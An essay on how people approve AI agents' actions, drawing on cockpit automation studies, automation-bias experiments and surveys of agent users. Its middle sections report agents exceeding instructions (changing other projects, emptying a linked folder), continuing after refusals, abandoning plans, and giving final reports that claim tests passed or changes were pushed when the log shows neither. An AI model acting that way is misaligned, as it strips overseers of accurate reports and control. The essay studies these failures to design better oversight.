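An approver can find a goal conflict by comparing the request with what she knows about the situation, but she can find an implementation conflict only by predicting how the machine will behave or by noticing the conflict while the machine is acting.

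Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

Pilots miss extra actions by the automation because of how they monitor a modern cockpit. Olson reports that they have moved from scanning all the instruments to checking the ones that should confirm what they expect. One of those checks fails if the automation does less than expected, but they all pass if it does more. Similarly, an approver who has approved the deletion of a folder may check that the folder is gone and that the disk has free space. Both are true, so she has no reason to open the linked folder that the agent also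 emptied.

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to detect the error still missed it. Olson blames the clutter of similar-looking numbers on the page.

When the equipment automatically loaded a clearance into the autopilot and flight computer, pilots were also less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tackled the wrong problem, such as an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand had probably prompted the other pilots to compare it with their current altitude. Approving an AI's proposed action with one click removes the same opportunity to notice an error.

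Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and hadn't yet seen enough unusual cases to make up for it. An approver may go through a similar period some months after her training, when she no longer seems to need supervision.

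Olson (1999) adds in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind this work, that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in the automation is harder to explain, because one might expect distrust to make people check more.

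Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots had more reason to be alert than on an ordinary flight. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often pilots would miss such conflicts in practice.

### The same pattern in AI agents

In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what an agent said it was doing and what it did. During a travel-planning task, the list of steps included "click July 4th" for the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. An approver would have been right to accept a request to select 4 July, and the trip would still have started on the wrong day. She could have detected the error by comparing the list with the screenshot, but not by reading the list alone. This small study can't show how common the error is today.

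An agent can also do more than its user wanted without breaking any rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others too. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. In both cases, the permission settings correctly limited where the agent could act, but the practitioner's instructions covered only part of that area.

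A third interviewee approved an action and got a different result from the one they expected. On another occasion, they refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Continuing was not necessarily a violation, since users often want an agent to find another route.

The survey suggests that many practitioners have gaps in their understanding of agents. Although 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. 63.6% said they looked more carefully at unexpected requests, which is sensible but offers little protection when a request looks routine and only its side effects are unexpected.

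#### Plans that agents abandon

People who approve a plan instead of each action may be surprised when the agent departs from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a software log of the agent's actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had stated.

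The agents had stated these plans, but the developers had not necessarily approved or even read them. The percentage is also approximate. A language model extracted the steps from the agents' writing, and a manual check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the text. Such invented steps would make agents appear to abandon more steps than they did. But the comparison sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another could appear to have kept to its plan.

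It can also be unclear which plan the user has approved. In 535 sessions, the agent produced both a formal task list and a plan in ordinary prose. The two overlapped little, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. A user who approves the task list may therefore never see the more detailed plan that the agent later follows.

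Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), so departing from a plan is not necessarily a mistake. But this is weak evidence about rare, serious harm, because only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and code corrections are a poor measure of the damage from deleting an archive.

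#### Reports that resemble the plan

The agent's final report is often the main feedback its user gets. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, sessions had a median of 59 actions, and reports had a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Any readable report has to leave out most of the details, so whether it includes the departures from the plan matters more than how many actions it covers.

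To investigate this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well the sequence of steps in each report matched the plan and the log. Suppose that an agent plans to read a folder, compress the logs and test the archive. It reads the folder, compresses the logs and skips the test, but reports all three steps. All three reported steps appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log. Their index is the difference between these shares:

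3/3 − 2/3 = +0.33.

A positive index means the report matches the plan better than it matches the agent's actions. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of this increase follows from how the index is defined. The index can be positive only if the agent has departed from the plan, because a report can't match the plan better than it matches a log that contains every planned step in order. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of misleading reports than it appears.

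Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. A user who had approved a plan ending in "run the tests" would have found what she expected in the first report.

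### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

A flight computer in the same state responds to the same input in the same way, so pilots can learn its unexpected behaviours. Olson recommends practising awkward cases on desktop simulators. A pilot who knows that changing the runway deletes the altitude limits can check them after every change.

Agents built on language models are less repeatable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that these models can vary their output even on settings meant to remove randomness, and can behave differently between versions of the same service. An approver who has watched 50 runs in which an agent compressed logs before deleting them has learned what it usually does, but the next run may differ. Training still helps her understand typical failures, but it can't replace checking the effect of each important action.

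Cockpit research applies more directly to the software around an agent than to the agent itself, because the software's permission settings follow fixed rules, as a flight computer's modes do. A user who turns on automatic approval and forgets the next day that it is on has made the kind of mode error that pilots make.

Agents can also ask what an ambiguous instruction means, which the cockpit systems couldn't do. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, entered "R" in the flight computer to head for a navigation point called Rozo. The computer matched the letter to a beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around in mountainous terrain, where it crashed. Olson points out that the computer couldn't detect the ambiguity in an instruction to turn away from the destination. An agent can ask which of two folders called "archive" the user means, and most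 actions at an operations desk can wait for an answer. But designers can't assume that the agent will detect every ambiguity, so they still need safeguards that don't depend on it asking.

### Safeguards and their costs

Olson reports that asking a second person to confirm each request catches relatively few errors in the cockpit. Both crew members see the same displays and share the same understanding of the situation, so they tend to miss the same things. A second approver at the operations desk would help more if she had different information, such as a list of the company's contracts. The following procedures instead change what the approver knows or what her approval allows.

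A preview of what the agent will do should list any extra actions first, because people tend to miss them. "Also deletes 14 altitude limits" is more useful at the top of the screen than under a confirmation of the new runway. A preview takes time to build and read. It can also become outdated before the agent acts, so the system should check immediately before acting that the situation still matches the preview.

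*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, by NASA researcher Barshi (2024), recommends clear indications of a system's state, of coming changes, and of any condition preventing an expected change. The last kind might have helped the pilots of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983 and was shot down. Barshi thinks it likely that they failed to notice that the autopilot had remained in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode. Olson mentions a data entry error as a possible cause, so it is unclear whether such an indication would have prevented the accident.

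At the operations desk, the mode includes whether the agent is working on a test system or a live one, which permissions are active and whether any actions run without approval. A permanent indicator is easy to add, but people may stop noticing it. Olson links many mode errors to indicators that failed to attract the pilot's attention and to mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. The display should therefore highlight mode changes, and the request should include the mode when it affects the decision, as in "Delete 1,460 files from the live server."

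An agent should ask for approval again when its new action affects another server or account, touches more data, or is harder to undo than the approved one. For example, approval to compress a folder shouldn't allow an agent to delete it. Asking about every departure from a plan would create a lot of work for the approver. If an agent abandoned 27.7% of the steps in a six-step plan, it would make one or two extra requests per task, mostly about harmless changes. The company has to define in software which changes require a new request, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

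**Approvals should expire.** Suppose that at 10:05 the approver allows an agent to delete some logs because the backup contains a copy. The agent is busy until 14:00, and by then another agent has removed that copy. Her decision was sound when she made it, but acting on it now could lose the logs permanently. The approval should have lapsed when the backup changed. It should also have had a time limit, in case the system failed to detect the change.

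Broader approvals need limits too. Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish permission for one action from permission that lasts for a session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste. A company could end a session's permissions when the approver's shift ends, so that the next approver does not inherit permissions they don't know about.

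Expiry adds work. If 5% of the 584 approvals in a shift expired before the agent acted, the approver would receive 29 more requests. At 40 seconds each, these would take 19 minutes and raise her occupancy from 83% to 87%. In the simple queueing model used earlier, the mean wait would rise from 200 seconds to about 280 seconds. Shorter limits would reduce the risk of acting on old information but add requests, so a limit of several hours may be enough for actions whose circumstances rarely change.

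**Report what was done against what was approved.** The system should prepare this comparison from its own log. For the deletion of the log folder, it might look like this:

| | Approved | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Log folder | Delete 1,460 files | Deleted 1,460 files |
| Backup | Keep the existing copy | Copy present at 11:20 |
| Anything else | No changes | Emptied a linked folder of 340 files |

The last row matters most because the approver would not have known to look for that change. A claim about a result should also link to the action that checked it. If the agent says that the tests passed, the report should link to the test run or state that the log contains no test run. Reading these reports takes time, but the approver need only see those that contain a difference. Because the comparison is made after the agent has acted, it can't prevent harm and is most useful for changes that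 the company can still reverse.

**The design should define what happens if nobody answers.** Under management by consent, the agent must wait for an answer, but waiting partway through a job can cause damage. Suppose an agent stops the order-processing service to move its database, then asks for permission to delete the old copy. Customers can't place orders until someone answers. The agent should either ask before it stops the service or restart the service while it waits.

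The rule should also specify who receives the request next, when it lapses and what the agent may do in the meantime. An agent that gets no answer should not try to achieve the same effect by another method, although it can continue with unrelated work. These limits will leave some jobs unfinished overnight, and passing requests to a second person means paying someone to be available.

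## Matching trust to the system's reliability

An approver who can't check everything has to take some of it on trust. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as approving a deletion without opening the folder.

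An approver's trust can be too high, too low or about right for the system's reliability. Lee and See add that trust can match the system's average reliability but fail to vary with its reliability on each task. If the approver at the operations desk believes that her agents are right 99% of the time, she is correct about the 600 proposals as a whole but trusts the proposed refunds too much, because 4.5% of them are wrong.

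People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* trusted an agent but doubted that it did what it claimed. The same developer stopped reading what the agent wrote when they had three hours to deliver some work. Low reliance doesn't necessarily show distrust either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies an AI tool drafted to patients' messages. But the tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many of the unused drafts are not evidence about trust.

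### Two approvers with the same approval rate

To measure trust, a company can ask approvers how likely they think each proposal is to be sound. To measure reliance, it has to compare their answers with the truth. In an invented test, Asha and Ben each review the same 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound:

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
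| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance (share of unsound proposals accepted) | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance (share of sound proposals rejected) | 5% | 20% |
| Average stated confidence that a proposal is sound | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The agents are right 80% of the time, and both approvers accept 80% of proposals with an average confidence of 80%, so their average trust matches the agents' reliability. But Ben accepts sound and unsound proposals at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

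Over-reliance in this table is 100% minus the catch rate, and under-reliance is the false rejection rate. Both measure only outcomes. If Asha studied a faulty proposal for two minutes and still approved it, that counts as over-reliance, although her problem was a lack of knowledge rather than excessive trust. A record of whether she opened the evidence helps distinguish the two causes.

For the Brier score, suppose that both approvers state 95% confidence in every proposal they accept and 20% in every one they reject. A sound proposal counts as 1 and an unsound one as 0. Asha's score is the average squared gap between her confidence and the truth:

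(76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.80² + 16 × 0.20²) / 100 = 0.07.

The same calculation gives Ben a score of 0.25. A colleague who said "80%" every time would score 0.16, which is better than Ben, without distinguishing between proposals. A score therefore needs to be compared with the score from a constant answer. When only 1% of proposals are unsound, someone who always says "99%" gets a score that looks excellent, 0.0099, without identifying any of the unsound proposals.

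These measures don't cover problems that never reach the approver. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. An approver makes an error of omission if she assumes that a server is healthy because no agent has proposed any action on it.

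### How often people accept wrong advice

Reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients is much like approving AI-proposed actions. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. At that rate, four of the six unsound proposals in a shift at the operations desk would go ahead.

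In the same study, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no error, but it didn't drop for the four that did. The study was small and took place in a simulation, where a mistake couldn't hurt a patient. Physicians treating actual patients might be more careful, but they might also be busier.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

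| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists' experience made almost no difference. A hospital that checked only those cases would have judged the least experienced nearly as good as the most experienced. When the suggestions were misleading, even the very experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong.

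### How experience changes trust

Ten correct suggestions in a row are fairly weak evidence of reliability. After *n* correct answers and no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. That is 26% for ten answers and 3.7% for 80 sound disk clean-ups. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. These figures assume that the system's reliability stays the same, which it didn't in the mammogram experiment. All the readers in that experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later mistakes.

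The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed an error. If 1% of proposals are unsound and the approver catches 70% of them, she finds one about every 143 requests. If she catches only 13.6%, she finds one about every 735 requests, which is more than a full shift's work. Checking less carefully therefore makes the agents seem more reliable to her, which gives her less reason to check.

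*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which a system's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely on it too little later. People could therefore trust two agents with the same error rate differently, depending on when the errors occurred. If a company introduces its agents on trivial tasks, people may come to trust them too much, while starting with the hardest tasks may destroy trust.

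Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006) that errors on easy tasks are particularly damaging to trust. A person who sees a system fail at something simple may conclude that it can't handle anything difficult. That would be a sensible conclusion about a colleague, but an AI agent may misread a date and still correctly trace a network fault. The reverse inference is more dangerous. An approver who has watched an agent solve a problem she couldn't may stop checking whether it has the right customer.

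Operators' trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant fell when faults occurred and recovered only gradually (Lee and Moray, 1992). After a failure, an approver's trust should depend on the cause. If an agent refunded the wrong amount because it confused two currencies, she has reason to doubt its other foreign refunds but not its disk clean-ups. She can make that distinction only if somebody tells her the cause. Otherwise she may distrust all the agent's actions for a while and then go back to approving them as she did before.

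Most experiments can't detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes through repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is the difference an algorithm makes the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user. The sum of these two is the overall effect of using the algorithm from the start.

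Suppose an automatic checker raises a new approver's catch rate by ten percentage points, but after three months her catch rate with it is 15 points lower than a first-time user's. The overall effect is then a loss of five points, although a one-day trial would have shown a gain of ten.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares someone who has just lost the algorithm with someone who never had it. This would show whether approvers lose the skills that Bainbridge worried about. They recommend estimating all these effects by giving some people the algorithm throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their method assumes that the algorithm doesn't change, so a company that updates its agents every month would have trouble separating changes in its approvers from changes in the agents.

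### What controllers and developers check

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts the software showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another thought the software was "spot on" 90% of the time but was more careful in situations where it had caught them out before.

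Procter and Rouncefield describe this as trust with contours. The controllers know where a tool is strong or weak, which lets them work safely with it even though it is sometimes wrong. They learn this partly from one another, because they work in regular groups called watches, whose members swap tips and develop their own ways of using the tools. An approver who works alone would have to discover every weakness herself.

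Procter and Rouncefield (2026) report in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that controllers check a tool by drawing on awkward cases they remember from their own or a colleague's experience, and on a rough understanding of how the tool works. When in doubt, they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on tools for a decision. They adjust to people in the same way, using shortcuts with colleagues they know well and a more formal style with newly qualified ones.

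These accounts describe good practice but don't give the share of errors that controllers caught. A controller may be confidently wrong about where a tool is weak, or miss a weakness that has never caused visible trouble. Still, the method suits an approval desk. Staff could keep a shared list of confirmed errors, sorted by type of action, and read the relevant entries when a similar request arrives.

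The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed in mid-2025, had worked out their own rules of thumb for reviewing what agents produce. They were experienced users, and 12 worked for the same company, so developers elsewhere may do things differently. Some were very thorough. One approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on his knowing what it did. But many used one or more of these shortcuts:

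| Rule of thumb | What it saves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | Reading the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | Reading the code | The tests miss the problem, or the agent never ran them |
| A quick look will reveal any serious problem | Reading everything closely | The error looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The agent is wrong and nobody can tell |

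Relying on tests is the most defensible of these approaches, since a test can fail regardless of the agent's own assessment of its work. Several developers recognised that this approach depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they reviewed the test cases and took full responsibility for them. This is reasonable for a calculation but less so for deleting files, where the tests would have to cover every file that should be kept.

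Controllers check a tool more where they know it is weak, but these developers checked the agent less on subjects they knew little about. One had to trust the model about software libraries he had never used. Another released a feature in a programming language he had started learning a month before, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the same tendency among clinicians, who defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

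A developer who gave the same task to two agents was more confident when they agreed. How much their agreement should count depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If they misread ambiguous instructions in the same way, both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time, and their agreement would be almost no extra evidence that they are right. An approver who doesn't know enough to judge a request would do better to pass it to someone who does.

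### Approvals that don't reflect trust

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as similar requests kept coming. Others approved without much thought because they were in a rush. Growing trust was also a factor, as 31.8% said they watched an agent less once it had proved reliable. But a log of approvals looks the same whether people approved out of trust, out of habit or because of a deadline.

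A system that learns permissions from past approvals can stop asking careless approvers before careful ones. Suppose it stops asking about a type of action after 20 approvals in a row, and 4.5% of refunds are unsound. An approver who catches 70% of unsound refunds and rejects 2% of sound ones has about a 35% chance of approving any given set of 20, while someone who approves everything has a 100% chance. Even a perfect approver would have about a 40% chance of seeing 20 sound refunds in a row, so 20 straight approvals don't prove that refunds are safe.

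One alternative is to have users write the rules themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked less of the agents' overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

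Learning from approvals could still work if the system counted only decisions where the approver opened the evidence and somebody later checked the outcome. It could then propose a rule for the approver to accept, such as "Restart test servers without asking". The proposal should state how many outcomes the company has checked and how many were wrong. Learning would be slow for rare actions, but requests to approve those add the least to the approver's workload.

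### Remedies and what they improve

A remedy for over-reliance can raise the catch rate just by making people reject more of everything. If Ben rejected 40 of the 100 proposals at random instead of 20, his catch rate and false rejection rate would both double to 40%, and he would be no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between the two rates is a better measure. It is zero for Ben in both cases and 75 percentage points for Asha. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens, the gap rose from about 37 points with the conventional screen to 62 with the ledger, so people had become better at telling the requests apart as well as more suspicious.

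#### Displaying the system's confidence

An approver can use a confidence figure to decide which proposals to check closely, provided that the figure is lower for wrong proposals. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that agents explained their own actions incorrectly about 10% of the time and sounded very confident when they did. If an agent reports 99% confidence in everything, displaying the figure can only encourage the approver to accept.

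The same paper cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that expressions of uncertainty in an AI system's answers help reduce over-reliance. That implies a higher catch rate, but it doesn't show how much correct advice people also rejected. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases were deliberately wrong. One group also received a two-part cue to prompt more careful checking. Because those physicians got both parts together, a difference between the groups wouldn't show the effect of either part alone.

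Past audit results are a better source of confidence figures for an approval desk than the agent's own estimates. An approver who knows that nine of the last 200 audited refunds were wrong can judge how reliable that type of action is, as the controllers do from experience. The error rate can't show which refund is wrong, so it should guide how long she spends checking a refund rather than whether she approves it.

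#### Explaining the proposal

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats of advice to radiologists. Advice with step-by-step reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI support, 7.2% compared with an answer without an explanation, and 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses.

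Accuracy can rise because people accept more correct advice, so these figures don't show how often people caught wrong advice. But *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that step-by-step reasoning supported more appropriate reliance, while the list of diagnoses increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. Perhaps radiologists can check each step against the image and find the one that doesn't fit, whereas a list of plausible diagnoses makes the wrong answer look well considered.

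*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The checklist that Microsoft's researchers tested also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, and it didn't increase the share of wrong answers they caught.

#### Deciding before seeing the proposal

If the approver forms her own view first, the agent's proposal can't shape it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. This is evidence that people catch more bad advice when these features are used, but that benefit has to be weighed against any sound advice they rejected.

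In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and then ranked them again. Their accuracy rose, but the improvement may have come entirely from the chatbot. No comparison group used the chatbot from the start, so we can't tell whether ranking the diagnoses first made any difference. Ranking first is still useful because it reveals when someone abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.

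The main drawback is the extra time. If forming a view took an extra minute per request, all 600 requests would take an extra ten hours, which is longer than the shift. The 100 refunds alone would take an extra hour and 40 minutes. A quicker version is to ask the approver one question before showing her the proposal, such as "How much does this customer's order entitle them to?" She can then compare her answer with the agent's figure. The pilots who entered altitudes by hand in Olson and Sarter's experiment seem to have benefited from a similar comparison.

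#### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

A general warning about AI errors is easy to give, but it doesn't identify the specific mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

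Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its top diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with misleading advice.

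The 20 hours of training didn't protect physicians in the trial from wrong advice. Because all of them had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A brief banner reading "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to do more than the training did. If such a warning changes behaviour, it may make approvers reject more proposals, right or wrong, because it gives them no reason to doubt one more than another.

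#### Practising with known failures

Practice on actual failures gives reviewers more specific knowledge than a warning does. A trainee could review a backup script that deletes the last copy of some logs, a refund in the wrong currency and a report of tests that never ran, mixed with sound requests that look similar. She would learn which evidence distinguishes the failures from the sound requests, knowledge that controllers build up over years.

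Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in the strengths and limitations of future agents, and Olson recommended practising awkward cases in a simulator. They base these recommendations on interviews, observation and pilots' mistakes, and neither reports a measured effect on the catch rate. Practice could also improve people's ability to spot only the types of failure they have practised. A company can check for this by training approvers on some types of failure and including other types in the test. The test also needs enough sound requests to show whether approvers have merely learned to reject more often.

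An update to the agents can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones, so the practice cases need revising after each update. Approvers also need regular practice at the work itself. UK air traffic controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector, and the operations desk could set a similar minimum.

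## When actions come faster than people can review them

Practice and a well-designed request help an approver only if she has time to use them. In some systems, actions are due before anyone could judge them. In others, any single action could wait, but there are so many that no company would hire enough people to review them all.

### When only seconds are available

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II. It warns the crew about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. According to Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, a guide to the US regulator's manual for pilots, pilots should follow the advisory immediately unless doing so would be unsafe. They must also tell air traffic control about any deviation this causes.

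The crew sees only the manoeuvre the system chooses. Slides from the regulator, the FAA, explain how it chooses. The system estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest, and issues no advisory if they will pass far enough apart horizontally. Otherwise, it compares climbing with descending. If only one would leave enough vertical distance, it chooses that one. If both would, it chooses the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's altitude.

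This looks like level 4 on the scale of automation, a suggestion that the person can accept or reject, but training has removed most of the choice. The crew takes on responsibility by refusing the suggestion, whereas an approver normally does so by accepting a proposal. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA says that a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". It also warns that hesitating, perhaps because a controller has cleared the aircraft to do something else, can cancel the system's protection.

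Obeying at once makes sense because a needless manoeuvre means only a small detour, while ignoring a correct advisory could kill everyone on board. The crew couldn't check the calculation in time anyway, so engineers and regulators check the rule beforehand and revise it. The message also has to name the action, because the crew has only seconds to respond. According to the FAA, one revision, version 7.1, replaced the advisory "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make it clearer that pilots had to reduce their rate of climb or descent.

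#### The Patriot missile in 2003

Crews of the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile, also had little time, but nobody could undo their mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified an American and a British fighter and shot them down, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Another Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same period. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report put friendly aircraft at 18% of engagements, which matches two of 11 targets.

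Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight times of two Iraqi missiles as three to four minutes and six to seven minutes. The crew had less time than that, because the radar first had to detect the missile and classify it. According to the slides, failing to fire at a missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while firing at a friendly aircraft could lead to fewer than ten.

If failing to shoot down a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill ten, firing would minimise expected deaths whenever the chance that the target was a missile exceeded 1%. If the missile would kill only 50, the threshold would be 17%. A crew can't work out which threshold is right while the target is approaching, so somebody has to set the rule in advance.

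CNAS (2017), an account by a psychologist who worked on Patriot, describes the system's semi-automatic and automatic modes, which correspond roughly to management by consent and management by exception. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance after the war. The panel called the operating protocol "largely automatic", as MIT Technology Review reported, and noted that operators had been trained to trust the system. It concluded, according to SpaceNews, that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

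A greater role for operators would have helped only if they had information that the radar did not provide. If the system labels a fighter as a missile and the operator approves the shot because the screen shows that label, the approval delays the shot without checking the label. The panel also criticised the poor performance of the identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Fixing those problems would have given operators a reason to disagree with a wrong label.

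They also lacked practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills that officers needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied as a result. Ten years after the war, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

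#### What approval amounts to in a few seconds

People have to make most of the judgments beforehand, when they choose the system's mode, the evidence it must have before acting, and the limits on its actions. During the event, a person can contribute at most one or two facts that the system lacks.

At the operations desk, an agent may disconnect a payments server immediately if the server looks hacked. The company has to decide in advance which signs of intrusion justify this and who may reconnect the server. If the company also gives the approver ten seconds to object, asking her to confirm the intrusion would be pointless, because she can't investigate it in that time. The company could instead ask her whether a security test is under way, which she can answer.

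### When there are too many agents

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They were doing research and engineering. Suppose that each agent asked for approval once an hour and that each review took 40 seconds. The number of people needed would be

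30,000 × 40 / 3,600 = 333,

and all of them would have to work without a pause. Keeping them busy no more than 70% of the time would take 476 people. Covering every hour of the week with people who each work 40 hours would take about 2,000 employees.

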